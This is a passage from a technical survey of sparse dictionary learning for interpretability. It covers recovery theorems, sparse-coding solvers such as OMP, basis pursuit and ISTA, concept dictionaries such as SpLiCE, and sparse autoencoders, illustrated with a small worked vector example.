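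Under this model, Spielman and colleagues prove two separate results. The first concerns uniqueness. If θ is at least 1/n and below a certain constant, then about n log n activations are enough to make the true factorisation the only one that is at least as sparse, with high probability. The second concerns the algorithm, which recovers every feature with high probability if N is at least a constant times n² log² n and

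$$\frac{2}{n} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}$$

for some constant α. On average, then, between 2 and about √n features may be active at once.

The square root arises because a wrong answer can have a smaller total absolute value than the correct one. Reading a single feature gives a total of about θN, because the feature is active on that many inputs. Suppose that w instead puts weight 1/(θn) on each of the θn features active in r. On a typical input, about θ²n of these features are active and their signs partly cancel, so the average reading has a size of about √(θ²n)/(θn) = 1/√n, and the total is about N/√n. This is smaller than θN when θ exceeds 1/√n. Spielman and colleagues confirm that the program almost always fails when θ is larger than 1/√n by a factor of about √(log n).

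For the 36 features in the AlphaZero example, √n is 6 and n² log² n is about 17,000, far fewer than the 640,000 activations that McGrath and colleagues collected. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so these are only orders of magnitude. For 4,096 features, the same formula gives more than a billion activations. Spielman and colleagues conjectured that n log n would be enough, and *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* (2016) addresses the conjecture with a modified algorithm that uses more pairs of activations.

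Their simulations suggest the formula is pessimistic. They used random dictionaries with n from 10 to 60, 1 to 10 active features, and only 5n log n activations, or about 1,200 for n = 60. The best variant of the algorithm, which steers each search away from the directions it has already found, solved almost every problem except those with n = 10 and six or more active features. K-SVD, a standard dictionary-learning algorithm, sometimes got stuck in a local optimum on fairly sparse problems, even with five restarts.

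### Up to a third of the features active

Sun, Qu and Wright (2015), in *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere*, removed the square-root limit by proving that an efficient algorithm can recover a square, invertible dictionary for any θ below 1/3. Nearly 100 of 300 features can therefore be active at once, where the linear program allowed only some small multiple of 17. The proof assumes the same kind of random model for the coefficients, with Gaussian values when nonzero, and again no noise. The number of activations needed is a fixed polynomial in n, 1/θ and the dictionary's condition number, which measures how close the features are to being linearly dependent.

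The improvement comes from dropping the linear constraint. Sun and colleagues whiten the activations, so that the features become nearly perpendicular, and then search over all vectors q of length 1:

$$\min_{\|q\|=1}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mu \log\cosh\!\Big(\frac{q\cdot z_i}{\mu}\Big)$$

where z_i is a whitened activation and μ is a small number. The function is a smooth version of the absolute value. A search over a sphere is not a convex problem, so it could have many bad local minima. Sun and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it has none. Every local minimum is very close to the reading direction of one feature. At other points where the surface is flat, some direction curves downwards, and an algorithm that uses curvature can escape along it. The starting point therefore doesn't matter.

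FastICA also applies log cosh to whitened activations, so the two methods are closely related. The random model makes the coefficients both sparse and independent, so either property could explain why the method works. To test this, Sun and colleagues plotted the objective for coefficients whose strengths were correlated. The objective kept its helpful shape when features were rarely active and lost it when they were often active. With independent strengths drawn from a uniform distribution, the true directions changed from minima to maxima as activity increased. Kurtosis reverses in a similar way. For these coefficients, excess kurtosis is 9/(5θ) − 3, which is positive below θ = 0.6 and negative above it. Sun and colleagues concluded that their algorithm works because of sparsity. In all these plots, however, each feature still switched on and off independently of the others, so the plots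 provide little evidence about features that occur together.

They also tried a simpler method on real data, though not on network activations. They cut photographs into 4,096 patches of 8 × 8 pixels and fitted 64 perpendicular directions to each photograph from 100 random starting points. The final values of the objective differed by less than one part in a thousand, so local minima seem to be less of a problem in practice than they could be in theory.

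### Comparing activations in pairs

Both of these results need n to be at most d. Two groups working at about the same time got past this limit by assuming that the features are nearly perpendicular. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, start from the inner product of two activations:

$$a\cdot a' = \sum_{p,\,q} c_p\, c'_q\, (f_p\cdot f_q)$$

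If the two activations share exactly one feature, and active coefficients have magnitude at least 1, then one term in this sum does too. The other terms are small because the features barely overlap. So an inner product above 1/2 in absolute value is a sign that the activations share a feature.

How well this works depends on k. In 4,096 dimensions, random directions typically overlap by about 1/64. If coefficients are ±1 and two activations share no feature, their inner product is a sum of k² terms of about this size. For k up to 5, the sum would stay below the threshold of 1/2 even if every term had the same sign. With random signs, the terms mostly cancel, and the sum is typically only k/64. At k = 20, however, that is 0.31, and about 11% of unrelated pairs exceed the threshold. In a dictionary of 100,000 features, only 0.4% of pairs would share a feature, so false matches would far outnumber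 true ones.

Activation 1 may share one feature with activation 2 and a different one with activation 3, so knowing which pairs share a feature is not enough to group activations by feature. Arora, Ge and Moitra link every pair of activations whose inner product passes the threshold, then count how many other activations are linked to all three members of each group of three. If the three have a feature in common, at least a fraction k/(2n) of all activations should be linked to all three, since any activation with that feature probably is. If they don't, the number is much smaller, provided k is below about n^(2/5). This test sorts the activations into n overlapping clusters, one per feature, with each activation in k of them.

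Once the clusters are known, the first singular vector of each cluster points almost exactly along the feature that all its activations share, because the other features vary. Averaging the activations also works, after flipping the signs of those where the shared feature has a negative coefficient, and becomes more accurate with more data.

Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013), in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, link activations in the same way. For each linked pair, they collect all the activations linked to both and check whether these are mostly linked to one another. If so, the group's first singular vector is an estimate of one feature. Its error doesn't shrink to zero with more data, because slight overlaps with other features tilt the singular vector. When all active coefficients are ±1, they can remove this error by using the approximate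 dictionary to solve for each code, rounding the coefficients to −1, 0 or 1, and recomputing the dictionary by least squares. This refinement requires even sparser codes, with k at most about the smaller of d^(1/5) and n^(1/6).

The conditions compare as follows, leaving out constants:

| Result | Features | Directions | Active at once | Activations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | n = d | Linearly independent | Up to √n | n² log² n |
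| Sun and colleagues | n = d | Linearly independent | Up to n/3 | A polynomial in n |
| Arora, Ge and Moitra | n can exceed d | Nearly perpendicular | Up to n^(2/5) and √d/log d | (n²/k² + nk²) log n |
| Agarwal and colleagues | n can exceed d | Nearly perpendicular | Up to n^(1/4) and d^(1/4) | n log n + n log d |

The pair-based methods would fail on the running example, which the linear program solves easily. An activation equal to f1 and another equal to f2 have an inner product of 0.6, so they pass the threshold even though they share no feature.

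### Where real activations break the assumptions

Independent on-off patterns are probably the least realistic assumption. Suppose that a general weekday feature is active on 10% of inputs and a Monday feature on 4%, always together with the weekday feature. The Monday profile is still easy to find because it is the sparsest. But adding any multiple of it to the weekday profile creates no new nonzero entries, so counting nonzero entries can't identify the weekday profile. If both features always have a coefficient of 1 when active, subtracting the Monday profile from the weekday profile leaves a "weekday other than Monday" profile. This is nonzero on only 6% of inputs, so counting selects it over the true weekday profile. Its writing direction is that of the weekday feature, while the Monday profile's becomes the sum of the weekday and Monday directions.

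Dorrell finds the same tendency in dictionary learning without assuming any particular source for the data. At an optimum of the usual objective, no feature is active only when another feature is active. Peng and colleagues note the extreme case, in which two features are active on exactly the same inputs and can't be separated.

Other kinds of dependence do little harm. Dorrell's analysis allows even strongly correlated features, as long as each covers its full range of values while the other is off. Mutually exclusive features, such as "mammal" and "fish", are stable if their directions are perpendicular or if at least half of all inputs contain none of them. The theorem of Arora, Ge and Moitra also allows small groups of features to occur together more often than chance would predict, but only by a constant factor.

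These methods should also start from activations that haven't been centred, because subtracting the mean, a routine step in PCA and ICA, turns every zero coefficient into a small negative number. The theorems for square dictionaries assume that active coefficients are negative as often as positive, which doesn't suit concepts that are either present or absent. A second theorem by Arora, Ge and Moitra drops this assumption but limits k to about d^(1/4), or 8 in a layer with 4,096 dimensions.

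Noise is the most serious obstacle for the linear program. Suppose a feature has coefficient 1 on 1% of inputs, and the noise has standard deviation 0.1 in every direction. Along a reading direction of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the other features, the feature contributes at most 0.01 to the average absolute reading, while the noise contributes about 0.08. The program would therefore mostly minimize the length of w, which pulls w towards r and away from the reading direction. Spielman and colleagues name the lack of noise and the square dictionary as the two clear limitations of their result. The pair-based method of Arora, Ge and Moitra can handle Gaussian noise if it has more data. In a real layer, however, features too weak to recover would act as further noise, and their coefficients are unlikely to be Gaussian.

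### Use on neural networks

No one appears to have applied the linear program or the pair-based algorithms to neural network activations. Hänni and colleagues didn't include them among their methods for the few-feature case. Interpretability researchers do know of them, since *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), a study of sparse autoencoders, cites the improved analysis of ER-SpUD.

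Some recent work uses related methods. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) assumes that there are few features in total and that few are active at once. To find types of reasoning step, it trains a sparse autoencoder on one activation per sentence, with a deliberately small dictionary and a low limit on how many units can be active in a sentence. The paper describes this as, in effect, subspace clustering. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a subspace-clustering algorithm, but applies it to an autoencoder's writing directions to find groups that may encode one variable together. The Stanford AI Lab has described using K-SVD on transformer embeddings.

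When n is at most d, scale is a weak reason to prefer autoencoders, though it is the usual one. Barez and colleagues explain that conventional dictionary methods are too slow for modern language models because they solve for each activation's code separately. In this case, though, once the linear program has found all the reading directions, which takes about n log n successful choices of r, a single matrix multiplication gives the code of any new activation. For a layer or a set of prompts with a few dozen features, nested features and noise are therefore likely to cause more trouble than computation time.

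## Finding the active features when the directions are known

Sometimes an analyst already has the feature directions, perhaps from the decoder of a trained autoencoder or from a list of words, and only needs the code of each activation. When n is at most d and the directions are linearly independent, the analyst can find the code with linear algebra. When n exceeds d, finding the code is hard even with a perfect dictionary.

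Finding the active features is difficult because features can cancel. In the running example f2 = 1.2·f1 + f3, so 1.2·f1 − f2 + f3 = 0, and adding any multiple of this combination to a code leaves the activation unchanged. The activation (0.6, 0.8) therefore has infinitely many codes, (1.2t, 1 − t, t) for every value of t, including the two given earlier. A dictionary of 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions has at least 95,904 independent combinations that cancel this way.

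The usual remedy is to choose the code with the fewest active features. This can work only if no other code for the same activation has as few, which depends on how the directions are arranged.

### Three measures of a dictionary

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its features that are linearly dependent. Kutyniok (2012), in *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing*, gives the theorem that k is less than half the spark if and only if every code with k active features is the only one with k or fewer that produces its activation. If two codes with at most k active features produce the same activation, their difference involves at most 2k features and produces zero. When 2k is less than the spark, those features are linearly independent, so the two codes must be identical.

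For f1, f2 and f3 the spark is 3, so only codes with k = 1 are guaranteed to be unique. The largest possible spark is d + 1, and randomly drawn directions almost always reach it, which would guarantee uniqueness for k up to d/2. But computing the spark of a given dictionary is NP-hard, and knowing that a code is unique doesn't give a fast way to find it.

Mutual coherence is much easier to compute. It is the largest overlap between any two features:

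$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} |f_i \cdot f_j|$$

If k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, the sparsest code is unique, and orthogonal matching pursuit and L1 minimisation, two fast methods described below, will find it. The running example has coherence μ = 0.6, so the bound is 1.33 and the guarantee again holds only for k = 1.

The coherence bound is convenient but very cautious, and *Compressed Sensing for Wireless Communications* (2015) calls it too strict in general. Among 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.1, so the bound guarantees recovery for up to 5 active features. No arrangement of that many directions can have a coherence below 0.015, so the bound can never guarantee recovery for more than 33. Because coherence is the largest overlap between any two directions, one pair of similar features can weaken the whole guarantee. If the directions for "Monday" and "Tuesday"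 overlap by 0.6, the guarantee drops to 1 active feature, however well spread the other 99,998 directions are.

Two refinements improve the coherence guarantee a little. The first uses the Babel function, μ₁(r), which is the largest total overlap that any feature has with r others. Recovery is certain if μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1. Suppose one pair overlaps by 0.4 and all others by at most 0.01. Coherence then guarantees recovery only for k = 1, while the Babel function guarantees it up to k = 11. The second refinement uses the sizes of the coefficients. *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay* (Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen, 2014) proves that the condition for orthogonal matching pursuit relaxes towards k < 1/μ when each active coefficient, in decreasing order of size, is much smaller than the one before. With a coherence of 0.1, that raises the limit on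 k from 5 to 9.

The restricted isometry property gives much better guarantees, because it concerns whole groups of features instead of pairs. A dictionary has this property of order s, with constant δ_s below 1, if

$$(1-\delta_s)\,\|c\|^2 \;\le\; \|Fc\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta_s)\,\|c\|^2$$

for every code c with at most s active features. In other words, the dictionary nearly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. The relevant order is 2k, since the difference between two codes with k active features can involve 2k. Kutyniok reports that L1 minimisation recovers every such code if δ_2k is below √2 − 1, or about 0.414, and that later work raised the limit to 0.473. If a code also has many small coefficients, the error is at most a constant times their total size divided by √k.

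| Property | What it guarantees | Can it be computed? | For f1, f2 and f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark | A unique code if k < spark/2 | Not for large dictionaries | 3, so k = 1 is safe |
| Coherence μ | A unique code that fast methods find if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 | Easily | 0.6, so k = 1 is safe |
| Restricted isometry | Recovery by L1 minimisation if δ_2k < 0.414 | Not for large dictionaries | δ_2 = 0.6, so no guarantee |

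The last entry shows that the restricted isometry condition is sufficient but not necessary. The code (1, −1, 0) has a squared length of 2, while its activation (0.4, −0.8) has a squared length of 0.8, so δ_2 is at least 0.6. L1 minimisation still recovers every single-feature code in this dictionary.

Random directions satisfy the property with high probability once d is at least a constant times k log(n/k). But learned dictionaries aren't random, and no one can compute δ_2k for a dictionary of realistic size. In practice, a simulation is more informative. The analyst sums k randomly chosen features with known coefficients, adds noise, runs the solver and counts how often it finds the right features. The result describes typical codes rather than the worst case, and it is only as realistic as the simulated coefficients.

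### Two explanations of one activation

The activation (0, 1.6) lies outside the guarantees. It equals both f2 + f3 and 1.2·f1 + 2·f3. Both codes have two active features, so we can't choose between them by counting active features.

L1 minimisation picks the code with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. The sums here are 2 and 3.2, so it returns f2 + f3. This code reconstructs the activation perfectly, but it is wrong if the network produced the activation from f1 and f3.

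L1 minimisation makes this mistake whenever f1 and f3 both have positive coefficients, because replacing 1.2·f1 + f3 with f2 lowers the sum by 1.2. Yet it recovers every positive mixture of f1 and f2, or of f2 and f3, so success depends on which features are active as well as on how many. For example, if f1 stood for Paris, f2 for the Seine and f3 for rivers, the code for a text about Paris that also mentioned some other river would include the Seine.

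### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) builds the code one feature at a time:

1. Start with no active features, and let the residual (the part still to be explained) be the whole activation.
2. Take the dot product of the residual with every feature, and add the feature with the largest absolute value.
3. Refit the coefficients of all the chosen features by least squares.
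4. Subtract the new reconstruction from the activation to get the new residual.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are k features or the residual is small enough.

On (0, 1.6), f2 and f3 tie for the largest dot product, at 1.28. If OMP takes f2, the residual is (−0.77, 0.58). Its dot product is 0.92 with f3 and −0.77 with f1, so OMP takes f3 next. The refit gives f2 and f3 coefficients of 1, the same code as L1 minimisation.

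The two methods can give different codes for (2.6, 0.8), the activation with true code (2, 1, 0). OMP correctly takes f1 first, with a dot product of 2.6. This leaves a residual of (0, 0.8), which has a dot product of 0.64 with both f2 and f3. Depending on how it breaks the tie, OMP returns either the true code or (3.2, 0, 1). L1 minimisation returns the true code because its absolute values sum to 3, compared with 4.2 for the other. This fits the general pattern described in *A New Performance Guarantee for Orthogonal Matching Pursuit Using Mutual Coherence* (Emadi, Miandji and colleagues, 2016): L1 methods need weaker conditions for exact recovery but require more computation.

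Plain matching pursuit skips the refit in step 3, so a coefficient changes only when its feature is chosen again. On (0, 1.6) it gives f2 a coefficient of 1.28 and f3 a coefficient of 0.92, then has to alternate between the two features to correct these values. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the residual shrinks at every step and eventually contains only what the dictionary can't express. They also note that matching pursuit can handle strongly overlapping features if the overlaps stay within small groups.

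With noise, it is better to decide when to stop from the largest dot product than from the length of the residual. The search stops when that dot product is no bigger than noise alone would produce. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 4,096 dimensions and there are 100,000 features, this threshold is about 0.1·√(2 ln 100,000), or roughly 0.5. The length of the residual is a poor guide because the noise alone has a length of about 6.4, and one missing feature with coefficient 1 would raise this only to about 6.5, which is within the normal variation of the noise.

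Some applications let the code grow until the reconstruction is good. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) runs OMP on the output of image models and searches for the right number of active concepts for each image, with a minimum of 650. A code with that many active concepts can't be guaranteed unique unless d is at least 1,300. With fewer dimensions, the code can still be a useful description of the image, but it may not identify which features the network used.

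### Basis pursuit

Basis pursuit is L1 minimisation with an exact fit:

$$\min_c \sum_j |c_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Fc = a$$

Unlike counting active features, this is a linear program, and standard software solves it as follows:

1. Split each coefficient into a positive part p_j and a negative part q_j, both at least zero, with c_j = p_j − q_j.
2. Minimise the sum of all the p_j and q_j, subject to F(p − q) = a.
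3. Stop when the solver certifies that no better solution exists, and read off the coefficients.

If features can't have negative coefficients, the analyst simply leaves out the q_j.

Every code for (0, 1.6) has the form (1.2t, 1 − t, 1 + t). For t between −1 and 1, the sum of absolute values is 2 + 1.2·|t|. The answer is sparse because this sum has its minimum at a sharp corner, t = 0, where the first coefficient is zero. Minimising the sum of squares instead generally spreads the activation over all available features, because squares have no such corners.

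Basis pursuit has no penalty to tune, but it has to explain the noise exactly too. A noisy activation will typically get a code with about d active features, most of them spurious. The remedy is to allow some error and put a price on the coefficients:

$$\min_c \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|a - Fc\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |c_j|$$

Statisticians call this the lasso. The penalty λ determines how much a feature must improve the fit before it can enter the code.

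### ISTA and FISTA

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) solves the lasso with nothing more than matrix multiplications and a threshold:

1. Start with every coefficient at zero. Choose a step size η of 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of FᵀF.
2. Compute the residual a − Fc.
3. Add to each coefficient η times the dot product of its feature with the residual.
4. Move each coefficient towards zero by ηλ, and set it to exactly zero if it would cross.
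5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the coefficients hardly change.

For (2.6, 0.8) with λ = 0.1, the first round gives (1.45, 1.22, −0.48), with all three features active. Later rounds remove the third, and the coefficients settle at (1.94, 0.94, 0). The active features are correct, but both coefficients are 0.06 too small because the penalty pulls them towards zero. Refitting these two coefficients by least squares restores the correct values, 2 and 1.

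The first round of ISTA resembles the encoder of a sparse autoencoder. If coefficients can't be negative, it multiplies the activation by a matrix, subtracts a constant and sets negative results to zero, as a ReLU encoder does. The encoder does this only once, and Costa and colleagues point out that recovery in one step is guaranteed only for dictionaries with low coherence. Further rounds of ISTA can correct errors from the first, because each round updates the code using the part of the activation that the current code doesn't reconstruct.

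FISTA (fast ISTA) takes each step from a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction it last moved:

$$y_t = c_t + \frac{s_{t-1}-1}{s_t}\,(c_t - c_{t-1}), \qquad s_t = \frac{1+\sqrt{1+4s_{t-1}^2}}{2}$$

where s starts at 1. The guaranteed gap between the current and the best value of the objective then falls in proportion to 1/t² instead of 1/t. After a hundred rounds the difference can be substantial, and the extra arithmetic is negligible.

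The size of the noise is a good starting point for λ. A feature that isn't in the code stays out as long as its dot product with the residual is below λ. For the noise and dictionary in the OMP example, λ should be around 0.5 to keep out almost all false features. But this also removes real features with coefficients below about 0.5, and shrinks a coefficient of 1 to about 0.5 before any refit. Lowering λ lets in weaker real features, but also more false ones. If λ exceeds the largest dot product between the activation and any feature (2.6 in the example), every coefficient is zero.

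The easiest way to compare how much computation the methods need is to count passes through the dictionary. One pass computes a dot product with every feature. An SAE encoder needs one pass, which takes about 410 million multiplications for 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions.

| Method | Cost per activation | Stops when | Analyst chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMP | About k passes | k features are active, or the rest looks like noise | k or a threshold |
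| Basis pursuit | A linear program with up to 2n variables | The solution is optimal | Nothing, but noise must be negligible |
| ISTA and FISTA | Two passes per round, often for hundreds of rounds | The coefficients settle | λ |

### What a linear readout costs

Since solvers are so much slower, it would be convenient to read every coefficient with a fixed direction b_i and skip the search. The price is a wider layer: as mentioned earlier, a linear readout can work with order k² log n dimensions, while a non-linear method such as basis pursuit needs only order k log(n/k). Garg and colleagues also proved that a linear readout can't manage with many fewer. Even with the best choice of reading and writing directions, d has to be at least of order

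$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{n}{k}$$

which is below k² log n by only about a factor of log k.

The number of dimensions needed grows with k² because interference from the active features can add up. If coefficients lie between −1 and 1 and each feature is read along its own direction, every other active feature adds an error of up to μ, the largest overlap between two directions. The errors from k of them can therefore total kμ, and keeping that total below a tolerance ε requires μ to be below ε/k. For random directions, μ is of order √(log n / d), so making it k times smaller requires k² times as many dimensions.

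This argument doesn't rule out cleverer choices of b_i, because reading directions can differ from writing directions. The proof of the lower bound covers them too:

1. Put the dot products b_i · f_j in an n × n matrix. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each reading has to respond to its own feature. Its rank is at most d.
2. By a theorem of Alon, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere has a high rank. If d is too small, every group of about n/(4k) features must therefore contain a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
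3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, turns this into a count. If every group of that size contains an interfering pair, there are so many pairs that some reading direction picks up interference from at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of these interfere with the same sign. On an input where exactly those k are active, the reading is off by more than ε, although its own feature is absent.

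Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout doesn't remove the square, because both preserve the order of the readings. If a linear readout can't separate inputs with a feature from inputs without it, neither can a neuron built on that readout. The network's next layer consists of such neurons, so a solver may recover coefficients that this layer can't.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) illustrates the gap between linear and non-linear recovery with an example of a million features, 100 of them active. The formulas give about 920 dimensions for non-linear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery, so a layer with 4,096 dimensions would be wide enough only for non-linear recovery.

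Both figures set unknown constants to 1, so they indicate only orders of magnitude. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) notes that the exact constant in k log(n/k) isn't known in general. For L1 minimisation with random directions, Kutyniok describes more precise work by Donoho and Tanner that locates the point where recovery of typical codes begins to succeed. For these values, that point is at about 1,300 dimensions.

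A more serious problem with the figure of 20,000 is that the lower bound for recovering coefficients applies only if ε exceeds √5·k^{3/2}/√n, which is 2.2 here. That is more than the error from reporting zero for every feature, so the theorem gives no useful bound in this case. Garg and colleagues focused mainly on k of order log n, which is about 14 for a million features. With k = 10 the condition is easily met, and the same formulas give 115 and 500 dimensions.

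Their bound is quadratic in k because it also requires the readout to work on every possible set of k active features, including one whose interference terms all have the same sign. On a typical input, the terms vary in sign and mostly cancel. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) puts the typical interference at √(k/d). With random directions, the largest error among n readings is greater only by a factor of order √(log n), so on the order of k log n dimensions are enough to keep every reading accurate on most inputs.

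Suppose all 100 active features have coefficient 1 and the directions in the 4,096-dimensional layer are random. The interference then has a standard deviation of 0.16. If we count a feature as active when its reading exceeds 0.5, we find nearly all 100, along with about 690 false ones. Raising the threshold to 0.75 leaves about one false feature and misses five or six real ones. This result is usable even though the layer is supposedly five times too narrow. But a feature with coefficient 0.3 would be hard to distinguish from interference, whereas L1 minimisation could recover it exactly if there were no noise.

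### Where a known dictionary comes from

A trained SAE is the most obvious source of directions. The analyst keeps its decoder directions, discards the encoder, subtracts the decoder's bias from each activation and runs a solver with non-negative coefficients. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, mention earlier work that did this to compare SAE dictionaries quickly. But a solver can't correct wrong directions, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that wrong directions were the main problem with the SAEs they tested.

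Leask and colleagues build a dictionary from stored activations. They run matching pursuit on each new activation, and if the squared error exceeds a threshold, they scale that activation to length 1 and add it to the dictionary. Each direction is therefore labeled with the prompt and token that produced it. But a stored activation is itself a sum of several features, so a code in this dictionary shows which earlier contexts the new one resembles without showing which concept they share.

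Words can also supply the directions. The model CLIP maps images and text into the same space, so the embedding of the word "coffee" can serve as a direction for coffee in pictures. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) uses a dictionary of 15,000 such directions in 512 dimensions. They come from the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 two-word phrases in image captions, after removing near-duplicates with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

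Image and text embeddings occupied different regions of the space, so Bhalla and colleagues subtracted the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average concept embedding from each concept embedding, then rescaled them all to length 1. They then solved a non-negative lasso for each image. A penalty of about 0.2 to 0.3 gave 5 to 20 active concepts per image. Allowing negative coefficients improved the reconstruction slightly but brought in concepts that weren't in the picture.

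No coherence guarantee covers codes with this many active concepts. Even the best arrangement of 15,000 directions in 512 dimensions would guarantee recovery of at most 12 active concepts, and the directions for real words overlap far more than in that arrangement. The evidence for SpLiCE is therefore empirical. Its codes preserved much of CLIP's accuracy at classifying images. Setting the concepts "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero lowered accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%. However, the reconstructed embeddings were often no closer to the originals than those from a dictionary of random directions. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to information in the embeddings that is unrelated to the image's meaning.

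A word missing from the dictionary causes a different kind of error. SpLiCE described pictures of curly-coated retrievers as a mixture of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". The description is apt, but the solver can only use directions in its dictionary, so the result doesn't show that CLIP represents the breed as a sum of those three concepts. Adding the class names to the dictionary raised accuracy considerably.

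Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea inside language models in *PaCE*. They took 40,000 common words, had GPT-4 write about 30 short contexts for each, and used the model's activations on those contexts to extract one direction per word at each layer. Their solver adds a small penalty on squared coefficients to the lasso, which makes the coefficients more stable when directions are nearly linearly dependent. GPT-4 marks the concepts that are undesirable for a given task, and the method removes their contributions from the activation but keeps the residual that the directions don't explain.

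The running example shows why a full code helps with such edits. The common shortcut for removing f1 from (2.6, 0.8) is to delete the vector's whole component along f1, which leaves (0, 0.8) and also removes the part of f2 that lies along f1. The code gives f1 a coefficient of 2, and subtracting 2·f1 leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is f2.

The directions can also come from a model's own vocabulary. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) gives each token a direction and uses a non-negative version of OMP to explain how an activation differs from the average for other concepts. Such vocabularies contain many near-synonyms, which raise the coherence. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reduces this redundancy by repeatedly picking the concept that adds most to those already chosen, and finds that a much shorter list performs almost as well. A list chosen this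 way has at most d concepts, all linearly independent, so every activation in their span has exactly one code. However, anything the discarded words described now appears as a mixture of the remaining ones.

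## Learning more features than dimensions: sparse autoencoders and other dictionary methods

The solvers in the previous section need a known dictionary. When a layer holds more features than dimensions and their directions are unknown, an analyst has to learn the directions and the codes together. Classical dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders both do this by looking for directions that give the activations sparse codes.

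### Alternating between codes and directions

Classical dictionary learning puts both unknowns into one objective. In the version that Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, analyse, this is the lasso summed over all N activations:

$$\min_{F,\,C}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\|a_i - Fc_i\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |c_{ij}|\Big) \quad \text{subject to } \|f_j\| = 1$$

The directions need a fixed length because otherwise the penalty could be made as small as desired by lengthening them and shrinking the coefficients. As with NMF, finding F and C together is hard, but finding either one with the other fixed is much easier, so the usual algorithms alternate:

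1. Start with random directions, or with randomly chosen activations scaled to length 1.
2. Keep the directions fixed and solve for the code of each activation, for example with OMP or FISTA.
3. Keep the codes fixed, update the directions by least squares, and rescale them to length 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective stops falling.

K-SVD updates one direction at a time in step 3. It takes the activations that use the direction, subtracts the other features' contributions, and replaces the direction with the first singular vector of the remainder.

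The alternation can get stuck. Suppose the three activations are f1, f2 and f3 from the running example, and each code may have one active feature. If the starting directions are (1, 0), (0.98, 0.2) and (0, 1), then (1, 0) fits f1 exactly, and (0, 1) is the best fit for both f2 and f3, with a coefficient of 0.8 for each. The least-squares update leaves (0, 1) where it is, halfway between f2 and f3. No activation uses (0.98, 0.2), so that direction never moves. If the starting directions are closer to the true ones, a single round finds all three exactly.

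### The sparse autoencoder

Step 2 runs a solver on every activation in every round, which is too slow for hundreds of millions of activations. An SAE replaces the solver with an encoder that computes each code in one pass, a shortcut known as amortised inference. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$c = \sigma\big(W(a - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = Fc + b$$

The rows of W are the reading directions, the columns of F are the writing directions, and b and b_enc are biases. The function σ sets most of the coefficients to zero. Gradient descent adjusts all these parameters together to reduce the loss

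$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda\, S(c)$$

where S is a penalty on codes that aren't sparse. The number of hidden units is the SAE's width. Wide SAEs can be larger than the models they describe: Leask and colleagues point out that the largest public ones for Gemma 2 2B have almost 5 billion parameters.

SAE variants differ mainly in σ and S:

| Variant | Units that stay active | What sets the sparsity |
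|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Those with a positive value | A penalty on the sum of the coefficients |
| TopK | The K largest for each activation | The choice of K |
| BatchTopK | The B·K largest in a batch of B activations | The choice of K, which holds on average |
| JumpReLU | Those above a threshold learned for each unit | A penalty on the number of active units |

If an encoder uses f1, f2 and f3 as its reading directions, an activation equal to f2 gives dot products of 0.6, 1 and 0.28. A ReLU without biases would leave all three units active. Biases of −0.6 set the two false ones to zero, but they also reduce the correct coefficient from 1 to 0.4. The penalty on the sum also shrinks coefficients, as in the lasso. TopK with K = 1 and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.7 both return the correct code, (0, 1, 0). With K = 2, TopK also keeps the false reading of 0.6, because it keeps the same number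 of units for every activation. BatchTopK avoids this by letting the number vary within a batch. After training, it switches to a fixed threshold so one activation's code doesn't depend on the others in its batch.

JumpReLU's jump at the threshold has no useful gradient, so training relies on an approximate one. Reaching a particular sparsity level also takes trial and error with λ. TopK SAEs usually need an extra loss term that trains inactive units to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. Without it, many units can stop responding to anything, like the unused direction (0.98, 0.2) above.

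### Too wide: splitting and absorption

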